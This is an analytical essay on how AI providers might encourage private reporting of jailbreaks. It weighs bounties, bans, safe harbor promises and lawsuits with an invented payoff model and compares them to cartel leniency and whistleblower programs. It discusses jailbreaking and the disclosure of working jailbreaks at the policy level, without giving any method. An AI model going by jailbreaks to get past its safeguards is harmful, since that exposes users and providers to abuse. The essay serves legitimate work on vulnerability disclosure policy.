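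Independent review would be the stronger remedy, but companies might object that reviewers would have to see private logs and working jailbreaks. A provider could give a few trusted reviewers access under confidentiality agreements and let them reach their own decision. Reviewers would also need to be allowed to consider people without an institution, since a pseudonymous hobbyist may not know anybody at a partner university. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

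### Promises don't bind other companies or the state

A finder may have tried the same jailbreak on both Claude and ChatGPT. If only Anthropic has promised not to punish them, a careful report to Anthropic could still get them punished by OpenAI once the companies share the information.

GitHub's bounty program offers a partial solution. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets the company to promise not to take legal action against them. It also leaves out details that would identify the researcher. AI companies could do the same when they exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, and could also promise not to ban the researcher. The extra step would delay the warning, which is a disadvantage if people are already using the jailbreak.

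No company can grant immunity from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues point out that deliberately getting a model to produce certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the person's purpose. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research helps researchers avoid some charges. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company had asked the department for further guidance on AI.

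Even in a criminal case, a prosecutor will find it harder to argue that a researcher had no permission if the provider says it authorized the testing.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

No study appears to have tested whether a safe harbor leads more people to report jailbreaks privately. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the trade-offs of their safe harbor proposal needed more empirical analysis. When HackerOne launched its safe harbor text, it predicted that companies adopting the text would get better testing, but it gave no figures.

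Any estimate of how a promise not to punish would affect reporting is a guess based on what people have to lose. The effect should be largest among people who want to report, value their accounts, and believe the provider might ban them. It should be smaller among abusers with spare accounts or people who want immediate attention. If most researchers who fear a ban report anyway, even a well-written promise may bring in few extra reports.

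HackerOne could study this fairly easily, because companies will adopt its text at different times. It could measure how the number of valid AI reports changes after a company adopts the text, and compare that with the change over the same period at companies that haven't. As with bounties, it would also have to count public disclosures. Companies that adopt early are probably friendlier to researchers already, so a fairer test would randomly choose which of several willing companies adopts the text first.

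## Which mix of ban, reward and lawsuit leads people to sort themselves?

Nobody has measured how people respond when a provider combines bans, bounties and lawsuits, but a small model can show where these measures support each other and where they conflict. All the numbers in this model are invented. The provider wants people to sort themselves, which means that its rules lead researchers and abusers to choose differently, so their choices reveal which group they belong to.

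In the model, a person has found a working jailbreak. They can report it privately, publish it, or exploit it, which means using it to do harm or selling it. They pick whichever option is worth most to them:

- Reporting is worth b + r − q × c.
- Publishing is worth f − t × c.
- Exploiting is worth s − t × c.

I write b for the bounty, r for the credit a person gets for a private report, f for the fame from publishing, s for the gain from exploiting, and c for the person's loss from a ban. The provider bans someone for reporting with probability q, and it traces and bans someone who publishes or exploits with probability t, which I set at 0.5. Keeping quiet has a payoff of zero.

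| Person | Credit for reporting (r) | Fame from publishing (f) | Gain from exploiting (s) | Cost of a ban (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Hobbyist | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Abuser | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

A unit could stand for about $1,000. The researcher would lose the most from a ban because her work depends on her account, while the abuser has spare accounts. The next table shows what each person does under four policies, with the value of that choice in brackets.

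| Policy | Researcher | Hobbyist | Abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everyone identified, no bounty | Publishes (2) | Publishes (5.5) | Exploits (29.5) |
| Pay reporters 10 and never ban them | Reports (14) | Reports (11) | Exploits (29.5) |
| Also pay traced publishers 10 instead of banning them | Publishes (17) | Publishes (12) | Exploits (29.5) |
| Pay and exempt reporters, and sue half of the traced abusers | Reports (14) | Reports (11) | Reports (10) only if a lawsuit costs them more than 78 |

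### Why the bounty and the exemption work together

If the provider bans everyone it identifies, reporting earns the researcher 4 in credit but leads to a certain ban, which lowers her payoff by 20, for a total of −16. Publishing earns her 12 in fame with a 50% chance of the ban, so her expected payoff is 12 − 10 = 2. The hobbyist also does better by publishing.

Better tracing wouldn't persuade either of them to report. If the provider traced 70% of publishers instead of half, publishing would be worth −2 to the researcher, so she would keep quiet. The hobbyist would still publish. The provider would see fewer public jailbreaks and might think the policy was working, even though neither of them had reported a jailbreak to it.

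The researcher and the hobbyist both report once the provider offers a bounty of 10 and exempts reporters from bans, but the researcher needs the exemption and the hobbyist needs the bounty. With the exemption alone, reporting is worth 4 to the researcher, which is more than publishing, but only 1 to the hobbyist. If the provider pays the bounty but is certain to ban reporters, reporting is worth 8 to the hobbyist, which is more than publishing, but −6 to the researcher.

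The abuser still prefers 29.5 to a bounty of 10. The provider could raise the bounty to 30, but it would then have to pay everyone that much. Suppose 100 people each find a different jailbreak, and two of them are abusers. At a bounty of 10, the provider pays the other 98 a total of 980. At 30, it pays all 100 a total of 3,000. It therefore spends an extra 2,020 to divert two abusers, or 1,010 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm the two would have done.

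Zhou and Hui (2026) analyze this problem in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, using a much fuller model of software bounties. In the model, a bounty sorts hackers into three groups: people who search only because of the reward, people who would otherwise have attacked but now report, and people who attack anyway. The company gains most from the would-be attackers who switch. But it has to offer the same reward to people who were never a threat, so it may set the reward too low to attract some attackers it could afford to pay. Zhou and Hui cite Apple's approach as a partial remedy. Apple has paid at most half the maximum reward for a basic demonstration without a working exploit. An AI provider could similarly pay much more for a jailbreak that would be valuable to criminals than for a narrow one.

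Bounties always improve security in Zhou and Hui's model, but they can also lead a company to search less for flaws itself because outsiders are helping. The remaining attackers may then try harder because they have a better chance of finding a flaw first.

Even if no abuser switches, self-sorting makes abusers easier to find and bans more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people have found jailbreaks, 20 of them abusers. The test from the earlier example would flag 18 abusers and 49 others. If nine in ten of the harmless finders report and the provider tests only the people who don't, the same test flags the same 18 abusers but only about five others. The share of abusers among the people flagged rises from 27% to nearly 80%.

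### What happens if the provider pays after publication?

If the provider pays the bounty to the publishers it traces instead of banning them, both the researcher and the hobbyist go back to publishing, which becomes worth 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 17 to the researcher and 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 12 to the hobbyist. This happens even though the provider may have good reasons to pay someone who has already published, since the person may know of related methods or their work may be impressive.

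Better tracing now makes publishing more attractive, because a publisher is more likely to be paid. The hobbyist prefers publishing to reporting once the provider traces more than 40% of publishers, and the researcher does once it traces more than 20%. In practice, a publisher who wanted the money would probably come forward and collect the full bounty as well as the fame. Raising the bounty then couldn't persuade them to report, because it would raise the value of publishing by the same amount.

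The trouble here comes from paying people who publish, since lifting the ban alone would not cause it. If the provider neither banned nor paid them, the researcher would get 14 from reporting and 12 from publishing, and the hobbyist would get 11 from reporting and 7 from publishing. Both would still report, but the researcher's choice would be close enough that a little more fame could change it.

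The provider can still pay people who coordinate disclosure with it, since it has had time to respond and the finder can still get some of the fame. It should refuse payment only to people who publish without giving it that time.

### How large must the threat of a lawsuit be?

In the model, the provider traces half of abusers and sues half of those it traces, so an abuser has a one-in-four chance of being sued. If a lawsuit costs the abuser L, exploiting is worth 29.5 − 0.25L. Reporting is worth 10, so the abuser switches to reporting only if L is more than 78, or $78,000 at $1,000 a unit. The abuser must expect to lose that much if sued, so a judgment that no court can enforce against them doesn't count.

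The loss a lawsuit must threaten, L, depends heavily on how often the provider traces abusers. L would have to exceed 398 if the provider traced one abuser in ten, but only 38 if it traced all of them. Even the threat of a severe lawsuit may therefore do little to deter abusers who hide behind stolen accounts.

Harmless people will report jailbreaks only if they believe they are unlikely to be sued. Suppose the hobbyist thinks a report might lead to a lawsuit that costs him 78, but sees no such risk in publishing anonymously. He will stop reporting if he puts the chance of a lawsuit above about 7%, and the researcher will stop at about 15%. A larger threat lowers both thresholds, so a provider that uses one to deter abusers has to be more careful about whom it sues.

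An exemption for researchers can also weaken the threat of a lawsuit if abusers expect it to protect them. If an abuser who would otherwise be sued has a 50% chance of escaping by claiming to be a researcher, L has to exceed 156 instead of 78. Zhou and Hui find that a safe harbor can leave a company worse off for this reason. They suggest that companies state clearly what forfeits the protection and only protect testers who identify themselves. Amazon, for example, requires people in its bounty to include account information in the traffic they send while testing. An abuser can then either leave that information out, which makes the traffic easier for Amazon to notice and block, or create a false account, which may leave evidence.

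### How much risk will a researcher accept?

The researcher has to estimate q, the probability that the provider will ban her for reporting. Publishing is worth 2 to her, so without a bounty she reports only if 4 − 20q is at least 2, meaning q is at most 0.1. A bounty of 10 raises the expected value of reporting to 14 − 20q, so she reports if q is at most 0.6.

For anyone choosing between reporting and publishing, the general condition is:

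q ≤ t + (b + r − f) / c

Each extra unit of bounty raises the risk the researcher will accept by five percentage points, so the provider can offset some distrust with money. But a clear promise that lowers her estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.1 would have the same effect as four extra units of bounty, and the provider would give up very little by making it if it never meant to ban her.

The bounty also has to make up for any credit a researcher loses under a non-disclosure agreement. Suppose another researcher differs only in that publishing would bring her 22 in fame, perhaps because her career depends on it. Under the bounty and exemption, reporting is worth 14 to her and publishing is worth 22 − 10 = 12, so she reports. If the provider adds a non-disclosure agreement that removes her credit of 4, reporting drops to 10 and she publishes instead.

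The original researcher and the hobbyist would still report under the agreement, so the provider might conclude from its incoming reports that the clause did no harm. The provider could win back the missing researcher by raising the bounty above 12 or by letting her keep more than half of her credit, for example by allowing her to publish a general summary after a fix.

### What does the theory of self-reporting add?

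Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied how an authority should treat people who report their own harmful acts. Suppose an environmental agency catches one in ten factories that spill chemicals and fines each one it catches $100,000. A factory that spills and stays silent pays $10,000 on average. If the fine for factories that confess is slightly less than $10,000, confessing saves them money on average, but a spill still costs them almost as much as before. The agency can therefore get reports without giving up much deterrence.

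Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of such a scheme. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to look for people who have already reported themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk. Both advantages apply to jailbreaks. A provider can avoid spending a week tracing someone who was willing to come forward, and a doctoral student may prefer a brief, certain suspension to a small chance of losing her account permanently.

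The factory keeps the money it saved by handling its chemicals carelessly whether or not it confesses, but someone who reports a jailbreak privately gives up at least some of the fame from publishing it. If there were no bounty, and a report brought as much credit as publication brought fame, the general condition above would reduce to q ≤ t, meaning the provider would only have to treat reporters no more harshly than the people it catches. For the researcher, however, fame exceeds credit by 8, and the provider has to make up that difference with money or a lower risk of a ban.

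### Why should a provider refuse to pay people who exploit first?

If the provider paid every reporter and exempted them from punishment, an abuser would do best by exploiting the jailbreak for a month and then reporting it. The abuser would get 30 from exploiting it and 10 from the bounty, for a total of 40, compared with 29.5 for exploiting it without reporting it and 10 for reporting it immediately. The provider would learn about the jailbreak only after the harm was done, and would add to the abuser's profit.

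Refusing the bounty for late reports may not be enough when the provider is also threatening lawsuits. Suppose a lawsuit costs the abuser 100. Exploiting in silence is then worth only 4.5, so the abuser should report immediately and take 10. But if a late report brings immunity from the lawsuit, the abuser can exploit first and keep the full 30, as long as they report before the provider traces them.

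A provider would still rather hear about the jailbreak late than never. The theory of self-reporting suggests a way to encourage late reports without rewarding the delay. In this example, silence carries an expected penalty of 25.5 (0.5 for the possible ban and 25 for the possible lawsuit). The provider could offer late reporters a guaranteed penalty of 25, perhaps as a settlement in which they hand over most of their profits. A late report would then be worth 30 − 25 = 5 to the abuser, slightly better than silence but worse than reporting immediately, so the abuser would still have reason to report before doing any harm.

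The rule should cover exploiting a jailbreak, not ordinary delay in reporting it, since a strict deadline would punish a researcher for checking her findings carefully first.

### Lessons from cartel members who confess

Competition authorities use similar incentives against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A company that confesses can escape punishment if it meets certain conditions. The United States introduced such a leniency program in 1978 and expanded it in 1993, and the EU followed in 1996.

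To earn protection from charges under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* rules, a company must report promptly once it discovers the illegal activity, confess fully, cooperate, and try to compensate the people it harmed. It can't have forced others to take part or clearly have led or started the scheme. Protection is strongest if the company comes forward before the department has opened an investigation or heard of the scheme from anyone else. Its current directors, officers and employees then also escape charges if they cooperate. A company may still qualify after an investigation begins, but only if it is the first to come forward and the department doesn't yet have enough evidence to convict it. The department then decides whether to protect its staff.

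A provider could similarly distinguish between people who report before it traces them and those who report after. Someone who reports before could receive the bounty and the exemption. Someone the provider has already traced could keep their account but receive no bounty, provided they haven't published the jailbreak or done harm. This would give account A's owner a reason to cooperate, while still giving the next finder a reason to come forward sooner.

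The department also lets a company reserve its place in line, called a marker, by describing its conduct in general terms. No other member of the same conspiracy can get one while the first company holds it. A provider could similarly let a finder reserve a bounty with a short description and send the full report within a week. People who keep untidy notes would then have time to write an accurate report without losing their place.

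Members of a cartel feel pressure to confess because each knows that another may confess first. A person who finds a jailbreak alone has no accomplice who could confess, though a rival might report the same method first. A group that sells jailbroken access is more like a cartel. A provider could promise not to sue the first member who identifies the others, which might persuade the group's programmer to confess before its salesman does.

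The ban on leniency for ringleaders doesn't transfer well to jailbreaks, since the person who originates a jailbreak is often the one the provider most wants to hear from. The ban may not always help against cartels either. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which more participants became ringleaders when ringleaders were excluded from amnesty. One possible explanation is that partners trust a leader who can't confess safely.

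### Does leniency work against cartels?

Scott Hammond, then a senior US enforcement official, claimed in 2000 that leniency had uncovered more international cartels over the previous five years than search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. Later evidence is more mixed. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a study of 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. It found that investigations were about a year and a half shorter after the EU introduced leniency, but it found no increase in cartels detected. Another study found that a 2002 reform, which clarified how companies could get full amnesty, increased self-reports.

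These studies can't include cartels that nobody detected, just as a provider can't count the jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because researchers can see every secret agreement. Students typically play companies and earn money according to their profits. In most of these experiments, leniency makes cartels less common, but the ones that survive may be harder to break up. The students' agreements are much simpler than real cartels, though.

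Overly generous leniency can encourage wrongdoing. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 1999) showed that lower fines give companies a reason to betray a cartel but also reduce the expected cost of joining one. In the worst case, companies can plan the confession from the start and treat the reduced fine as a business expense. In European data, repeat offenders also received larger fine reductions, which suggests that some companies learned to use the program to their advantage. An abuser could do the same by exploiting one jailbreak after another and reporting each when it stops being profitable.

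The United States recently began paying informants in addition to offering forgiveness. In early 2026 it announced the first reward under a new antitrust program, $1 million to a person whose information led to a $3.28 million fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). An official said the program had set off a "frenzy" of new reports, though the government was describing its own work.

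The government normally pays antitrust whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the fine, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Awards $1 Million in First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Payment*. It may consider whether the whistleblower participated in the crime when it sets the amount, so participation doesn't automatically rule out a reward. This is more lenient than refusing to pay anyone who exploited a jailbreak before reporting it. But a whistleblower usually exposes other people, and the authority can take the reward out of the fine they pay. An abuser who reports their own jailbreak may expose nobody else, and the provider has to pay them with its own money.

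### Can finders trust the promise?

Once a provider receives a report, it has the method and knows who found it, so it can be tempted to break its promise. Refusing to pay the bounty saves 10, and banning the finder might please an executive or a worried official. The provider loses only if future finders hear that it broke its promise.

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a probability p that the provider will withhold the bounty and ban her. Reporting is then worth 14 − 30p, because if the provider breaks its promise she loses the bounty of 10 and the account worth 20. She will publish instead if p is above 0.4, and the hobbyist will if it is above about 0.42. One broken promise probably wouldn't raise most people's estimate of p that far, but a few well-known cases might, especially if the provider never explains them.

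Executives of the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen approached the US Justice Department in November 2002 and obtained a conditional promise of leniency under its program for cartels. The company's cooperation led to $62.5 million in fines against two other companies and jail for some of their executives, according to FreightWaves' *DOJ will not appeal decision against Stolt-Nielsen*. The department later revoked the agreement because it believed the company had broken the terms. In September 2006 a grand jury indicted Stolt-Nielsen, two subsidiaries and two executives.

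In *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al*, federal judge Kauffman (2007) dismissed the charges in November 2007, after the department failed to show that the company had materially breached the agreement. The Department of Justice said in *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007) that it was disappointed but accepted the ruling. Stolt-Nielsen kept its leniency, but only after nearly 15 months under indictment. The department may have sincerely believed that the company had cheated, so a finder who reports a jailbreak has to worry about honest disagreements over the conditions as well as bad faith.

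Companies that run bounties have also threatened finders. Zhou and Hui recount that the drone maker DJI once threatened legal action under the CFAA against a hacker who was trying to report a flaw through its bounty, after the two sides disagreed over a non-disclosure agreement. A dispute over terms can arise after the finder has already revealed enough to be vulnerable to legal action.

A secrecy clause can also make a provider's promise less credible. Finders judge a provider partly by how it treated earlier finders, but someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not know how much they can say about a dispute. The provider could promise that participants may always discuss whether it paid or banned them, as long as they don't reveal the jailbreak. It could also publish how many reporters it paid, refused and banned each year.

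The provider also has to keep its promise not to pay people who publish jailbreaks. Suppose account B's owner posts a jailbreak and then privately offers five related ones for a fee. Buying them might protect users this week, but if word gets out, the next finder will see publishing as a good way to start negotiations. A provider can reduce the temptation to pay by having a separate team decide who qualifies for payment, under rules that don't allow exceptions for especially useful people. The provider may still make an exception if the five jailbreaks are dangerous enough.

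### Wrong traces, several providers and other motives

In the model, the provider always traces the right person. In reality, the researcher might report a jailbreak privately on Monday, and a stranger who found it independently might post it on Tuesday. The provider could easily conclude that she had leaked it, so she would face some risk of a ban even from an honest provider. Without a bounty she accepts a risk of only 10%, so a few such mistakes could stop her reporting. The bounty raises the risk she accepts to 60%, so it also keeps her reporting despite some of the provider's errors.

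The model also has only one provider. If a jailbreak works on three companies' AI models, a finder might collect three bounties, but might also lose three accounts. Suppose the researcher has an account worth 20 with each company, and only the first promises not to ban reporters. If the first company passes her name to the other two and they ban her, she gains 14 and loses 40. Cartel members have a similar worry, because leniency from the government doesn't necessarily protect them from customers who sue for damages. Hinloopen and colleagues note that leniency applications in Europe have declined considerably, and that one suggested reason is a 2014 law that made damages claims easier.

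Competition between providers can also weaken a ban, since a hobbyist who loses one account can move to a rival. A company that pays for a report and shares the warning may protect its competitors' users for free. Each company therefore has a reason to let another pay, so bounties may be smaller than would be best for everyone. Zhou and Hui conclude that even a single company tends to offer too little, because it ignores some of the benefits to other people.

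Some people also choose for reasons that have little to do with gain. A researcher may report a dangerous jailbreak without pay because she doesn't want anyone to get hurt. Another may publish because he thinks the public has a right to know, and would turn down any bounty that required him to wait. Someone else may publish out of anger that the company ignored an earlier report, even if they lose their account for it.

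We could add these motives to the numbers for credit and fame, but if we did so only after seeing what people chose, the model could fit any choice and would predict nothing. A provider could instead ask finders beforehand how they would respond to different terms, then compare their answers with what they did. People might exaggerate how much money they need, so the answers would be only a starting point.
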